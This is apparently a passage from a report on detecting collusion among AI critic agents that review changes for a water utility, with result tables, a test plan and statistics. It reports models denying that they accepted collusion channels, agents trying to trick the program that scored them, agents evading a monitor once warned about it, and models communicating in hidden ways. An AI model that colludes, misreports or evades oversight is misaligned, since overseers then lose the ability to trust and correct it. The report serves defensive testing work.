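| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |

None of the models denied accepting the channel when the observer could check the record. The utility should therefore take its evidence from system logs instead of asking its critics what they did.

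The acceptance rates are harder to interpret. Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer, but in a game about bluffing, accepting a channel that nobody has called unfair may be an ordinary move. Sonnet 5 also refused when the prompt said the evaluator could *not* see its decision. It denied accepting fair tools too, so its denials may not be attempts to hide collusion in particular. The results are stronger evidence that wording and signs of observation can reverse a model's behaviour, which is a problem for any test that uses only one wording.

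### A test plan for the water utility

The utility can run its tests in a simulator with no connection to the plant, in these steps:

1. Prepare proposals with known answers. For example, 200 are sound, 100 contain the access routine, and 100 contain a fault that is just as hard to spot but gives the components no benefit.
2. Run the starting design on all of them with its ordinary instructions, as a baseline. Then run each critic alone, with no access to the others' messages or reviews.
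3. Change one design choice at a time and run the same proposals again. The choices to test include closing the workspace, resetting memory, replacing two critics with another model and changing the voting rule.
4. Test a few combinations, such as acting on any single objection with critics that run on different models, since some choices help only together.
5. Plant colluders. Instruct the proposer and one critic to hide the routine, then the proposer and two critics, and so on up to all five.

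The second set of faults in step 1 helps to distinguish collusion from error. Suppose the tests give these results for the share of faults that all five critics miss:

| Type of fault | Critics work alone | Critics share a workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Access routine | 10% | 34% |
| Equally subtle fault that benefits no component | 10% | 12% |

A shared blind spot would probably affect both rows. The workspace raises misses by 24 percentage points for the routine but by only 2 for the other fault. That 22-point difference is hard to explain as ordinary error, provided the two faults are equally subtle. If the critics missed the routine more often than the other fault even when working alone, that would point to tacit collusion. The utility could then look for the cause by changing what the routine gives the components access to.

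For each design, the utility should record both the harm and the lost performance:

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Access routines that pass review | Harm from collusion or error |
| Other faults that pass review | Harm from ordinary error |
| Sound changes that the critics block | Lost work |
| Days to a decision, computing cost and the engineer's hours | Delay and expense |
| Permissions and computing time that each component ends up with | Which components gain |
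| Messages that a judge model flags, with a sample checked by a person | Signs of planning |

Suppose closing the workspace cuts the share of access routines that get through from 34% to 10%, but raises the share of sound proposals blocked from 20% to 24%. With 200 sound proposals a year, the critics would block eight more. If the engineer needs half an hour to clear each false alarm, the utility would spend four more hours a year to stop 24 more of every 100 access routines. The utility should decide before the test how much lost work it would accept, so that the results don't influence the standard.

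The planted colluders need comparison groups. Some critics should receive the instruction to collude and refuse it, others should have a private channel for honest coordination, and others should choose for themselves whether to join. The utility should also vary the wording of the instruction, because the most hostile prompt isn't necessarily the hardest test. In Colosseum, a simple instruction to maximise the coalition's reward gave colluders a larger advantage than instructions that urged them to deceive and manipulate.

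To compare two designs fairly, the utility can save a group of components at one point and continue from there under each design, as Cahyono did. It will need a fair number of paired runs. The effect in the GPT-4.1-mini follow-up was about 0.29 standard deviations, and to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.29² ≈ 93 pairs.

Testing for collusion needn't be expensive, since all the experiments in Colosseum cost about $2,000. The program that scores the tests must be out of the components' reach, because the agents in the July 2026 incident tried to trick the program that scored them.

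### How much a clean result is worth

If the utility runs 300 independent trials and sees no collusion, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a system with a 1% rate would show no collusion in 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 200 proposals a year, a 1% rate would mean about two collusive reviews a year. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the utility would need about 3,000 trials.

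More trials don't help if the components behave differently in tests. Suppose the utility thinks there is a 30% chance that its design would collude in real use. If such a design would reveal itself in testing 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the 30% to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%.

If the components usually recognise the test, and it would therefore expose collusion 20% of the time, the same clean result lowers the probability of collusion only to about 26%.

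The larger models in Colosseum tended to gain less advantage from a private channel than the smaller ones. This could mean they collude less, or it could mean they recognised the test, but Nakamura and colleagues didn't measure recognition. The utility can make its tests harder to recognise by using real pump names and current dates, leaving out any mention of evaluation, and mixing test proposals with genuine ones. A conventional program then has to stop the test proposals from reaching a pump.

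A monitor's results can be too favourable for a similar reason. When Mohsin and Rahman warned all the agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. These agents were only told to evade the monitor and had not been trained to do so.

Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that later models may lack. GPT-4 had limited success at hidden communication in 2024, but in a different test, some pairs of 2026 models succeeded almost every time. The utility should therefore repeat its tests whenever a supplier changes a model, and keep the old results for comparison.

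The utility can also keep checking for collusion after installation. Idowu and colleagues describe how electricity regulators routinely screen bids and prices for suspicious patterns, and how authorities can follow up with a detailed audit. The utility could track how often all five critics pass changes that affect network access, and have an engineer inspect those proposals if the rate suddenly rises. This would not detect critics that had colluded from the start, because their rate would never change. To catch those, the engineer would also have to inspect a random sample of approved changes.
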